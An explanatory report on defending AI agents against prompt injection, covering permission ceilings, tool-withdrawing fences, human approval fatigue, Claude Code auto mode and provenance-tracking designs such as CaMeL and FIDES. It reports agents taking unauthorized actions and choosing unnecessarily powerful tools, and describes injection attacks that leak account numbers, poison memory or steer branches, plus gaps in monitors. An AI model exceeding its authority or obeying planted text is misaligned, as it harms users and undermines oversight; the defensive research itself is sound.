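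Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs failed because the ceiling was too narrow. In both, the initial prediction left out permission to write to the source code, so the patcher could not fix the bug. In another two, the runner worked out the correct edit but the orchestrator didn't pass it to an agent that could make it. The other three ended with passing tests but exceeded the time limit, so the researchers counted them as failures.

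Five runs reached the 900-second limit, but they explain only part of the delay. Without them, the mean would still be about 274 seconds, nearly twice the time with no restriction. Much of the extra time may have gone on repeated attempts, since the model tried again after a refusal in 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack. Setting up the sub-agents' permissions may also have added time, but the experiment did not measure these causes separately. It also did not allow human approval, and a person might have stopped the repeated attempts or supplied a missing permission.

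The difference between 33 successful attacks and 3 is large, but it was measured on only five small repairs with one model. A large rewrite or a change of software libraries would make the necessary permissions harder to predict. CapScope also does not control what an approved program does while running. Pytest runs the project's own code, which could contain an attack, so the agent still needs a sandbox. CapScope does not keep files confidential either, because the search commands it always allows can read outside an agent's permitted folders.

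### Do models grant too much or too little?

A frozen ceiling is only as good as the model's prediction, and models often make both kinds of mistake at once. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic tasks for coding agents. (*Beyond OAuth* uses the same name for an unrelated benchmark.) A model receives the instruction and a view of the computer, and must list the files the agent may read, write or execute. The researchers compare the list with human-reviewed labels and run programs to check whether the task and an attack would succeed.

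Leading models often failed to grant access to files the task needed, while granting access to others it did not need, some of them sensitive. Telling a model to be more cautious or more generous would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Giving models more time to reason did not help, because each made its own kind of error more consistently, with some granting too much access and others too little.

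Yan and colleagues got better results with two separate steps. The model first works through the task hypothetically and lists everything it might need. It then checks each item and removes any that are unjustified or too sensitive. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too few permissions, and made attacks less successful against every model tested. A system like CapScope could use the same two steps to set its ceiling.

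Models also use more authority than they need when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites tests of four models in which agents took unauthorized actions in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Prompt injection led to this less often than ordinary pressure did.

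Training can improve these choices if the training examples show which permissions each step needs. Records of successful work are a poor source of such examples because they show which files an agent opened but not which ones it had to open. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) instead uses skill documents, which describe the steps of a job and the tools and files for each step. A model turns each document into a practice task with a written procedure. A teacher agent follows the procedure, delegates some steps and sets the permissions for each sub-agent. A second model checks the results. Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed and became training examples. The examples leave out the written procedure, so the model in training has to work out the permissions from the task itself.

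The experiment trained two Qwen3.5 models and tested them on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing sub-agents. Precision here is roughly the share of granted permissions that the sub-agent needed.

| Model | Tool precision | File precision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before training | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after training | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
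| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 48.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | 57.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

Both models granted fewer unnecessary permissions and completed more tasks, so they were probably not just withholding access. Ordinary training data had the opposite effect on permissions. After the larger model trained on ToolMind, a collection of tool-use examples, its file precision fell from 35.4% to 24.1%, although it completed slightly more tasks.

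Even the better of the two trained models gave sub-agents a good deal of access they did not need. Its choices would be safer if they first went to a gate such as CapScope's, which could reject any that exceeded the frozen ceiling. The gate would not catch unnecessary permissions below the ceiling, so better training would still be needed to reduce those.

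## After the model reads untrusted text, should its skills be withdrawn or a person asked?

A ceiling such as CapScope's limits what an agent can do during a task, but the agent keeps the permissions under that ceiling even after it reads untrusted text. A designer who wants more protection from that point on has two main options. The harness can withdraw some of the agent's skills and tools for the rest of the run (a fence), or it can ask a person before the agent uses them. Meta's Rule of Two allows either.

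*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses both options mathematically in a framework called PlanTERS. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, has verified the results.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

In PlanTERS, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Ordinary code then follows the plan and uses the model for steps such as summarising an email. Every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through a monitor, a gate that tracks the run. An injected instruction takes effect when the model adds a call that is not in the plan.

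Noninterference, a traditional security standard, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. This is too strict for many useful agents. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The assistant violates noninterference even when nobody attacks it. Alice could write a list of what the assistant may release, but she would need a new list for every task.

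Dongol avoids both problems by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The two have the same plan and the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, for any two possible values σ₁ and σ₂ of the private data,

an attacker can tell σ₁ from σ₂ through the agent ⇒ an attacker can tell σ₁ from σ₂ through the reference agent

The attacker may send different text to the reference agent. Suppose an attacker emails Alice's assistant an instruction to send her calendar, and the model obeys. The assistant is still relatively secure against this attack, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting. If the attacker also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

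This standard can be too weak. Suppose the shop's agent tells customers whether their guess at a secret voucher code is correct. A customer could tell any two possible codes apart by guessing one of them, so the agent would still count as relatively secure even if an attack made it reveal the whole code. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, that rules out this case. The main result about fences also holds under the stricter version.

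### A monitor with and without a fence

The simplest monitor in PlanTERS keeps a set C of the tools that the agent may use at that moment. When the agent calls a tool t, the monitor makes its decision by a single rule:

allow the call if t ∈ C, and deny it otherwise

It updates the set as the run proceeds:

- after a trusted input v, C becomes C ∪ G(v)
- after a read of untrusted text, C becomes C \ R
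- otherwise, C stays the same

G(v) is the set of tools that the trusted input grants, and R is the set that an untrusted read removes. The monitor is a fence if R includes every tool that an injection could call. The monitor removes those tools in the same step as the read, so the model cannot call them after reading the injection.

In Dongol's main example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. The email contains an attacker's instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the web address.

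| Step | Leaky summariser (R is empty) | Fenced summariser (R contains the fetch tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the account number | Inbox and fetch tools available | Inbox and fetch tools available |
| Read the email | Both tools still available | Only the inbox tool available |
| The model tries to fetch the attacker's page | Allowed, and the attacker receives the account number | Denied |
| Show Alice the summary | Done | Done |

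The reference agent never fetches a page, so the leaky summariser is not relatively secure. The fence fixes this without hindering Alice's task, which doesn't need the fetch tool.

### The fence theorem

Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure on finite runs, provided that four conditions hold:

- The fence revokes every tool that an injection can call, at or before the first untrusted read.
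- Nothing restores those tools later in the run.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys planted instructions on a schedule fixed in advance.

The attacker may choose the schedule and which text the model treats as an instruction. The injected calls may contain any of the agent's secrets. But whether the model follows an instruction must not depend on a secret or on the monitor's response.

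The proof works because the agent and the reference agent differ only in the injected calls. The monitor denies each of these calls with no effect the attacker can see, and every other step matches a step of the reference agent. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

The third condition excludes attacks that work without an extra call. Suppose the plan reads a customer's message and emails the customer a copy. An injected program could replace the stored message with a secret, and the planned email would then deliver the secret. A fence can't stop this without also blocking that email. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes stops the attack if the fence covers reads as well as calls.

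The fourth condition is hard to guarantee in practice. A real model has the secrets and any refusals in its context, so they may well affect whether it obeys. Dongol leaves such models to future work.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. It doesn't cover leaks through the number of messages, and it requires refusals to be invisible to the attacker. In one of Dongol's examples, a private setting determines whether Alice's agent may use an internal tool. The tool itself reveals nothing, but if the monitor refuses the call and the attacker sees an error message, the attacker learns the setting. The shop should therefore keep the gate's reasons for refusing a call out of its emails to customers.

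### When to raise and lower the fence

A plan can also call a lock, which withdraws the email tool for the rest of the run. A lock called after the model reads untrusted text may come too late, because the model may obey a planted instruction any time after that.

| Version | Position of the lock | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | After the agent has read the untrusted email and then a secret | The secret |
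| Middle fence | After the untrusted email but before the secret | Private data already in memory, for instance from an earlier session |
| Early fence | Before the untrusted email | Nothing |

If the model's skills are restricted even shortly after it reads the email, it can send whatever else it holds before the restriction takes effect. This mistake is easy to make because the model has not yet read the secret that the task involves.

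Restoring withdrawn tools too soon is also dangerous. The shop's agent handles messages all morning and may need its email tool for each one. If the harness restores the tool for the second message while the first is still in the context, the model can use it to obey an instruction in the first. Dongol's fix is to start a fresh model session for each message and restore the tools only then. For a loop that never ends, the proof also requires that the model cannot keep obeying injections forever.

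A fresh session has to clear everything the model retains from untrusted text, including long-term memory. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page or document planted an instruction in the assistant's memory, which each new conversation then loaded. If the fence treats memory as trusted, the new session has both the dangerous tools and the planted instruction. Treating the memory load as an untrusted read fixes this, but the agent then loses those tools at the start of every session that uses its memory.

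### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover the shop's support agent, because the agent's model chooses each call as it goes. The agent has no plan made before the first untrusted read, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. This is a serious limitation, since the ordinary agent loop works this way. For the theorem to apply, the shop would have to rebuild its agent so that a planner wrote the steps before anyone opened the messages, and ordinary code followed them.

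Another reason the theorem doesn't cover the £900 refund is that relative security concerns leaks of private data. This refund sends money to a stranger and need not reveal anything. A fence that withdrew the refund tool would still block the £900 refund, but it would also block the £30 refund for the kettle.

Dongol also excludes systems with several agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, who could read the query and choose the reply.

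Even where the theorem applies, relative security doesn't measure whether the agent is useful. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities, so even a monitor that denies every call passes. Dongol's model of a reported attack on a GitHub agent shows how this problem could arise in practice. The attacker made the agent publish private data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. A fence blocks that pull request, but it would also block any pull request the agent needed for the user's task, which was to deal with the project's open issues.

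Removing a tool can also make an agent fail the comparison even though the attacker learns nothing new. Suppose a plan emails a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection also sends the secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the designer withdraws only the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the web request now counts as a leak. Designers therefore have to recheck the whole set of tools after each change.

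### Approving a tool or approving a call

Asking a person lets an agent keep using a tool after it has read untrusted text. Dongol gives two examples in which an agent reads an email, a person named Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The agent also has private data in its memory, but the plan doesn't include sending it.

In the first example, Alice's approval covers the next use of the email tool, whatever the message contains. After she approves her reply but before the agent sends it, the model follows a planted instruction and emails the private data to the attacker. That email uses up the approval, so the monitor denies Alice's own reply.

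A limit on the number of calls has the same weakness. If the shop allows one email per customer, an injected email may go out first and block the real one. In Dongol's example, the limit is safe only when the plan has used it up before the agent reads anything untrusted.

In the second example, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call, and the monitor allows only an email identical to the reply she approved. Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and that no other email does, whatever emails the attacker tries to inject. The proof again assumes that the model does not obey the attacker forever.

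The monitor still allows one leak, through the timing of emails. If the private data happens to be identical to Alice's reply, the monitor allows the injected email, which goes out one step before the planned email would have. An attacker who can measure the timing learns that the private data matches the reply. Such a match is very unlikely when the reply is long, but if the reply is "yes" or "no", the timing could reveal a private yes-or-no answer.

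Approving exact calls is therefore much safer than approving a tool, for roughly the same reason that ScopeGate checks argument values. But Dongol assumes that the attacker cannot influence the approval. If the model drafts a reply after reading a hostile email and Alice approves the draft without reading it, the gate will send it as written.

### Do people read what they approve?

Evidence from coding agents suggests that many people do not read permission prompts closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The rates are not directly comparable, since a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command.

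In an experiment described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

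The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer on a real project. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated reviewer the default. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that careless testers may not explain all of it.

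*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers similar evidence from code review. It follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on detailed comments fell by 22%. The typical change stayed about the same size, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period. These results are consistent with reviewers approving out of habit, though experienced reviewers may also have learned which agent-written changes need less attention. Reviewing code is also a different task from answering permission prompts.

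Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had let actions run without prompts in 80 of these, the prompt was uninformative in 31, and a few involved both. Prompts typically show a command rather than its effect on the files, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

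Human review can still help despite these results. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, found that human supervision helped avoid manipulative designs. But it also increased the supervisors' mental workload and narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen.

If a person's attention is limited, asking them more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards for the same coding agent. One asks a person about five actions. The other asks about hundreds of harmless actions, and the person becomes so tired that they approve a malicious one mixed in with them. The example is hypothetical, but it fits the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment.

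Many users deal with frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed all permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. "Don't ask again" is broader than the tool approval in Dongol's example, which expires after one call.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are built to look for another way to do a task after a refusal. This is useful if the user objects only to one method. But if the user objects to the purpose, approving exact calls has a disadvantage. A rejection also covers only one exact call, so the agent may propose a slightly different one.

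### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first tried to reduce the number of prompts. In October 2025, it added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, which lets the agent run commands freely within chosen folders and connect only to approved servers. The agent asks a person only when it needs something outside those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. Both limits are necessary because without the network limit, the agent could send sensitive files to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

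Anthropic later introduced auto mode, in which a language model takes over most approvals. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive tool results or the agent's explanations, so an attacker's text in a tool result does not reach it directly, although the agent may copy some of that text into a call.

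The classifier runs a quick check that flags anything that may be dangerous, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever was flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the slower check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

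In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

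In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence that auto mode prevents prompt injection, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automatic review can help, since a similar review mode reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

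A person or a classifier offers little protection when the attacker deceives the user. In an internal exercise described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The agent sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The classifier checks actions against what the user wants, and here the user made the request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft.

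It uses such limits for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, because people without technical training can't be expected to judge shell commands. Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen.

### A product that withdraws tools

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits what ChatGPT can do. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams, and OpenAI says most users do not need it. It became available to personal accounts in June 2026.

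It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live request to an attacker's site. It also turns off other features, including agent mode, deep research and file downloads. These fixed rules take effect at the start of a conversation, like Dongol's early fence, and apply even if the conversation contains no untrusted text. A user therefore loses live browsing even for a harmless question.

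OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges several gaps in the protection. The setting doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, administrators decide which connected apps remain available, and data may still be sent out through those apps.

A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. If that chat already contains a planted instruction, the model regains its tools while the instruction is still in the context. Dongol's fresh sessions prevent this mistake. Opening a new chat would be safer.

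Fixed rules also protect only the routes they cover. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Lockdown Mode left a route open, which researchers at the security company Check Point found and OpenAI has since closed.

### Saving the questions for unusual cases

The shop could both withdraw tools and ask a person. It could handle each customer's message in a fresh session and, before the agent opens the message, withdraw any tool the job won't need afterwards, such as web browsing. It can't withdraw the refund tool without giving up automatic refunds, but a gate that compares each refund with the payment record can approve the ordinary ones, so staff would not have to review every refund.

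Staff would then see only the unusual requests, such as one from a customer whose old card has expired. The prompt should show the order, the price paid, the new account and how the shop verified it. An approval should cover only that refund.

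## Can a gate track where an instruction or argument came from?

A gate that removes the refund tool blocks all later refunds, including legitimate ones. It could be more selective if it tracked where each value in a tool call came from.

Tracking where an instruction or argument came from is hard in an ordinary agent loop, because one model reads everything and writes every call, and its output does not show which text supplied a value. Designers have either kept untrusted values away from the model that makes the calls or tried to work out afterwards where each value came from.

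### Two models, one without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

Suppose a staff member asks for a summary of the latest customer message. The privileged model requests the message, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and sends back only a notice that VAR2 is ready. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display VAR2. A paragraph planted in the message may corrupt the summary, but the privileged model,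 which has access to the tools, never receives that text.

The one exception is that the quarantined model may return a category from a fixed list, such as "refund" or "delivery question", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list. Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes assistants less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

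Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a looser version of this split on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They started with 22,899 attack emails from an earlier public challenge, each meant to make an email assistant send an unauthorized message. They found that 649 of these worked against a single agent running gpt-5-mini, then tested those 649 against other arrangements. In the two-agent versions, a reader could read email and store a summary, while an actor could send email but saw only the summary. In the structured versions, the summary needed fixed fields for the sender, subject, content and action items.

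| Arrangement | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-text summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

Separating the tools produced most of the improvement. However, the attack success rate with no defence is 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had already worked once. Some might have failed on a second try even without a defence, so the table probably overstates the improvements somewhat.

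The OpenClaw design also breaks Willison's main rule, because the actor reads text that the reader wrote. In the full version, 63.7% of the injections leaked into the summaries. A validator looked for warning signs such as email addresses and familiar attack phrases, but Cheng and Tsao let flagged summaries through to measure the leak. The zero therefore depends partly on how the actor's model responded to what it read. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive the summary, which an attacker who knew the design would probably try first.

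### CaMeL follows each value

Even the strict dual-LLM pattern can send an email to the wrong person. If a task requires an address from a message, the quarantined model has to extract it, and a paragraph planted in the message can make that model return the attacker's address. The email then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model followed only the user's instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains the mechanism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

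Suppose a manager asks the support agent to email the kettle's buyer a confirmation of the refund. CaMeL would proceed like this:

1. The privileged model reads the manager's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan might fetch the customer's message, find an address in it and send the confirmation there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. To find the address, it gives the message to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
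3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags, so the address carries the tag "customer's message".
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. If the email tool requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses this call or asks the manager to approve it.

CaMeL's designers call the tags "capabilities", but a tag describes a piece of data and permits nothing by itself.

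The check gives the same result whether the message is honest or hostile. Even if the buyer typed the right address, the email would not go out without approval. A better plan would take the address from the shop's order record.

| | Address from the message | Address from the order record |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Whatever the quarantined model returned | The buyer's address on order 4417 |
| Source tag | Customer's message | Shop's record |
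| Result at the email tool | Refused or referred to the manager | Sent |

As with ScopeGate's policy for the kettle, the order number must also come from a trusted source. If the order number came from the message, the address should inherit the message's tag.

The tag that lists permitted readers limits disclosure. If only the staff and the buyer may read order 4417, the interpreter can block emails that would send its details to anyone else, even if the shop trusts the address.

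Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date, and users have to answer the approval requests. The CaMeL paper lists both burdens as limitations.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the dual-LLM pattern. But the FIDES planner chooses one call at a time, and can use whatever results are safe to show it, instead of writing a whole program at the start.

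Every value has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a combination of values is untrusted if any part of it is. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the value. For a combination of x and y,

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ann and Ben may each read only their own order, while the staff may read both. Only the staff may then read a report that uses both orders.

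FIDES can then enforce two basic policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, must be trusted. A call that sends data out must satisfy

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

The second policy alone would not stop a planted paragraph from causing an email, but it would limit who could learn anything from it.

The model's context also has labels. If an untrusted message entered it, everything the model wrote afterwards would be untrusted, and the first policy would block every consequential call. To prevent this, FIDES inspects each part of a tool's result before the planner sees it. It stores any part that would change the context's label in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still pass the variable to a tool. For example, if a policy required a trusted recipient but accepted an untrusted message body, the agent could forward a complaint to the warehouse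 without its planner reading it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With the policies on, they counted no successful attacks, after examining and rejecting three that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded as successes. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could open the variables and read the attacker's text. The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

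| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policies reduced the number of tasks completed, and FIDES recovered part of that loss everywhere except in travel. There the policies allowed many useful calls even after the model had read untrusted data, and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

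### A rule for each argument

PACT, a monitor that Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, propose, bases its rules on what each argument does. It assigns every argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. An email's recipient and a refund's destination are targets, while the body of an email is content. Values have four levels of trust. Trusted constants rank highest, followed by the user's words, tool outputs and external content. A value made from several sources keeps a list of all of them and takes the lowest level among them:

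trust(x, y) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

The monitor blocks a call if any argument falls below the minimum for its role. A customer's message could therefore supply the body of an email but not its recipient.

FIDES can set different rules for a recipient and a message body, and the CaMeL policy in Willison's example checks only the recipient, so Fan and colleagues are not quite fair in describing both systems as judging whole calls. In a first test with 17 scenarios and correct labels supplied, PACT made no errors. The versions of CaMeL and FIDES that Fan and colleagues built to represent whole-call rules completed 33.3% and 66.7% of the legitimate tasks. The test supports checking arguments separately, but it doesn't show that the original systems fail to do so.

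PACT's results are more informative when it has to infer the labels itself. It works with an ordinary agent, whose model reads everything, so no variable records where an argument came from. PACT first looks for exact matches with earlier values, then applies rules of thumb, and asks a language model about the remaining cases. On 20 real tools, it correctly identified an argument's role 87.1% of the time and its provenance 77.4%.

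With the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack on AgentDojo and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed about 30%. The security result is weak evidence that the defences work, though, because only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded against these models with no defence.

Another test supports tracking values across several steps. When Fan and colleagues removed this tracking from PACT, it still completed every legitimate task, but its security score fell from 100% to 80%. Without the tracking, an attacker's value can pass through an intermediate tool and lose the record of its origin.

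### PACE checks the route and the effect

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines provenance with authorization by running two checks just before each call. The path check uses a graph of how values have moved between sources, tools and files. It looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect and proposes a way to cut that route, usually by blocking the call. The effect check compares what the call would do with permissions derived from the user's request, including limits on resources, arguments and budget.

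Li and colleagues ran PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14 more. In their adaptive test, the attacker could try up to 50 times per case and succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. With only 30 cases, the true attack success rate with PACE could still be as high as 11%.

Provenance seems to deserve little of the credit. Li and colleagues also tested the parts separately with one model, and these are the AgentDojo results:

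| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check alone | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effect check alone | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete PACE | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check stopped the attacks but also most of the work. Complete PACE recovers that work partly by letting the effect check approve calls that the path check would block. Calls approved this way lose the guarantee that the route is cut. Li and colleagues prove that guarantee for a stricter version of PACE, which they did not test. These results give the shop another reason to rely on the payment record where it is enough to decide, and to use provenance only for values that no record can confirm.

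PACE also recognises secret data only in its original form or in one of a fixed set of encodings, so it misses data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up. The underlying problem, according to Narisetty and colleagues, is that software that monitors only tool inputs and outputs cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, but developers have to rebuild the agent to use them.

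### When untrusted text has to decide

A manager might ask the agent to refund everyone whose goods arrived broken. The agent can identify those customers only from their messages, so untrusted text has to determine whether it issues a refund. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this the deepest open problem for these defences. The usual answer is to ask the user, which brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

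In FIDES, the planner can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the message reports damage, and ordinary code ensures that the reply is only "yes" or "no". If it is "yes", a second query extracts the details into a variable, which goes straight to the tool. The attacker's text can therefore influence the planner's decision by only one bit. One bit can't carry an instruction to email someone the customer list, but a false "yes" can still start a refund that isn't owed.

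*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering. The attacker supplies false data that leads the agent down a branch already in its plan, without adding any new action. Agents that operate websites are especially exposed. They cannot know in advance what a page will show, so their plans need many branches.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built a benchmark of 101 tasks to study the problem. On the cases that ordinary agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against one with a dual-LLM design, so separating the two models hardly helped.

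Their fix, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits specify which sites the agent may contact. If COBRA has a description of a site's operations, the limits also specify which operations the agent may use there and with which values. Ordinary code checks outgoing requests against these limits. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and kept 97% of the dual-LLM agent's utility.

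However, Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if its action breaks the limits in force, so the zero result excludes harm done within those limits. In the shop, the refund branch might allow refunds of up to £30, paid only to the buyer's card. A customer who lied about a broken kettle would still get £30 back, as they might from a human clerk.

Provenance checks also do little to protect people from false text. A planted paragraph can make the quarantined model write a false summary, and a manager who believes it may then issue the wrong refund themselves. CaMeL explicitly excludes this kind of harm from its scope, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

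### Labels that start out wrong

All of these systems depend on correct labels at the start. Willison's 2023 design treats the user's own words as trusted, so a user who pastes in text from a web page makes that text trusted too. Similarly, an order record may look like the shop's own data but include a delivery note that the customer typed. If the shop labels the whole record as trusted, an instruction in that note reaches the planner.

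One repair is to label each field separately. FIDES supports this, so a developer could trust a sender's address that the mail server has authenticated while distrusting the body of the same email. Another is to distrust anything without a label, but Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. PACT assigns low trust by default to tools that read web pages, files or messages, but Fan and colleagues found that PACT's most important remaining failure was assigning too much trust to tool outputs.

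Benchmarks can make labelling look easier than it is. In their AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A shop doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### Leaks through steps that never run

Information can also leak through which steps a program runs. Suppose the shop keeps a private fraud flag on some customers. A plan sets a note to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the customer is not flagged. For a flagged customer, the note stays "yes", so a tracker that updates a label only when a value changes leaves the note marked as public, even though anyone who reads it learns that the customer is flagged.

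Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's tracking misses such flows. They also found a leak in how CaMeL retries a failed plan. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, and the loop that starts the next attempt is outside the tracked program. Repeated attempts could therefore reveal the secret one bit at a time.

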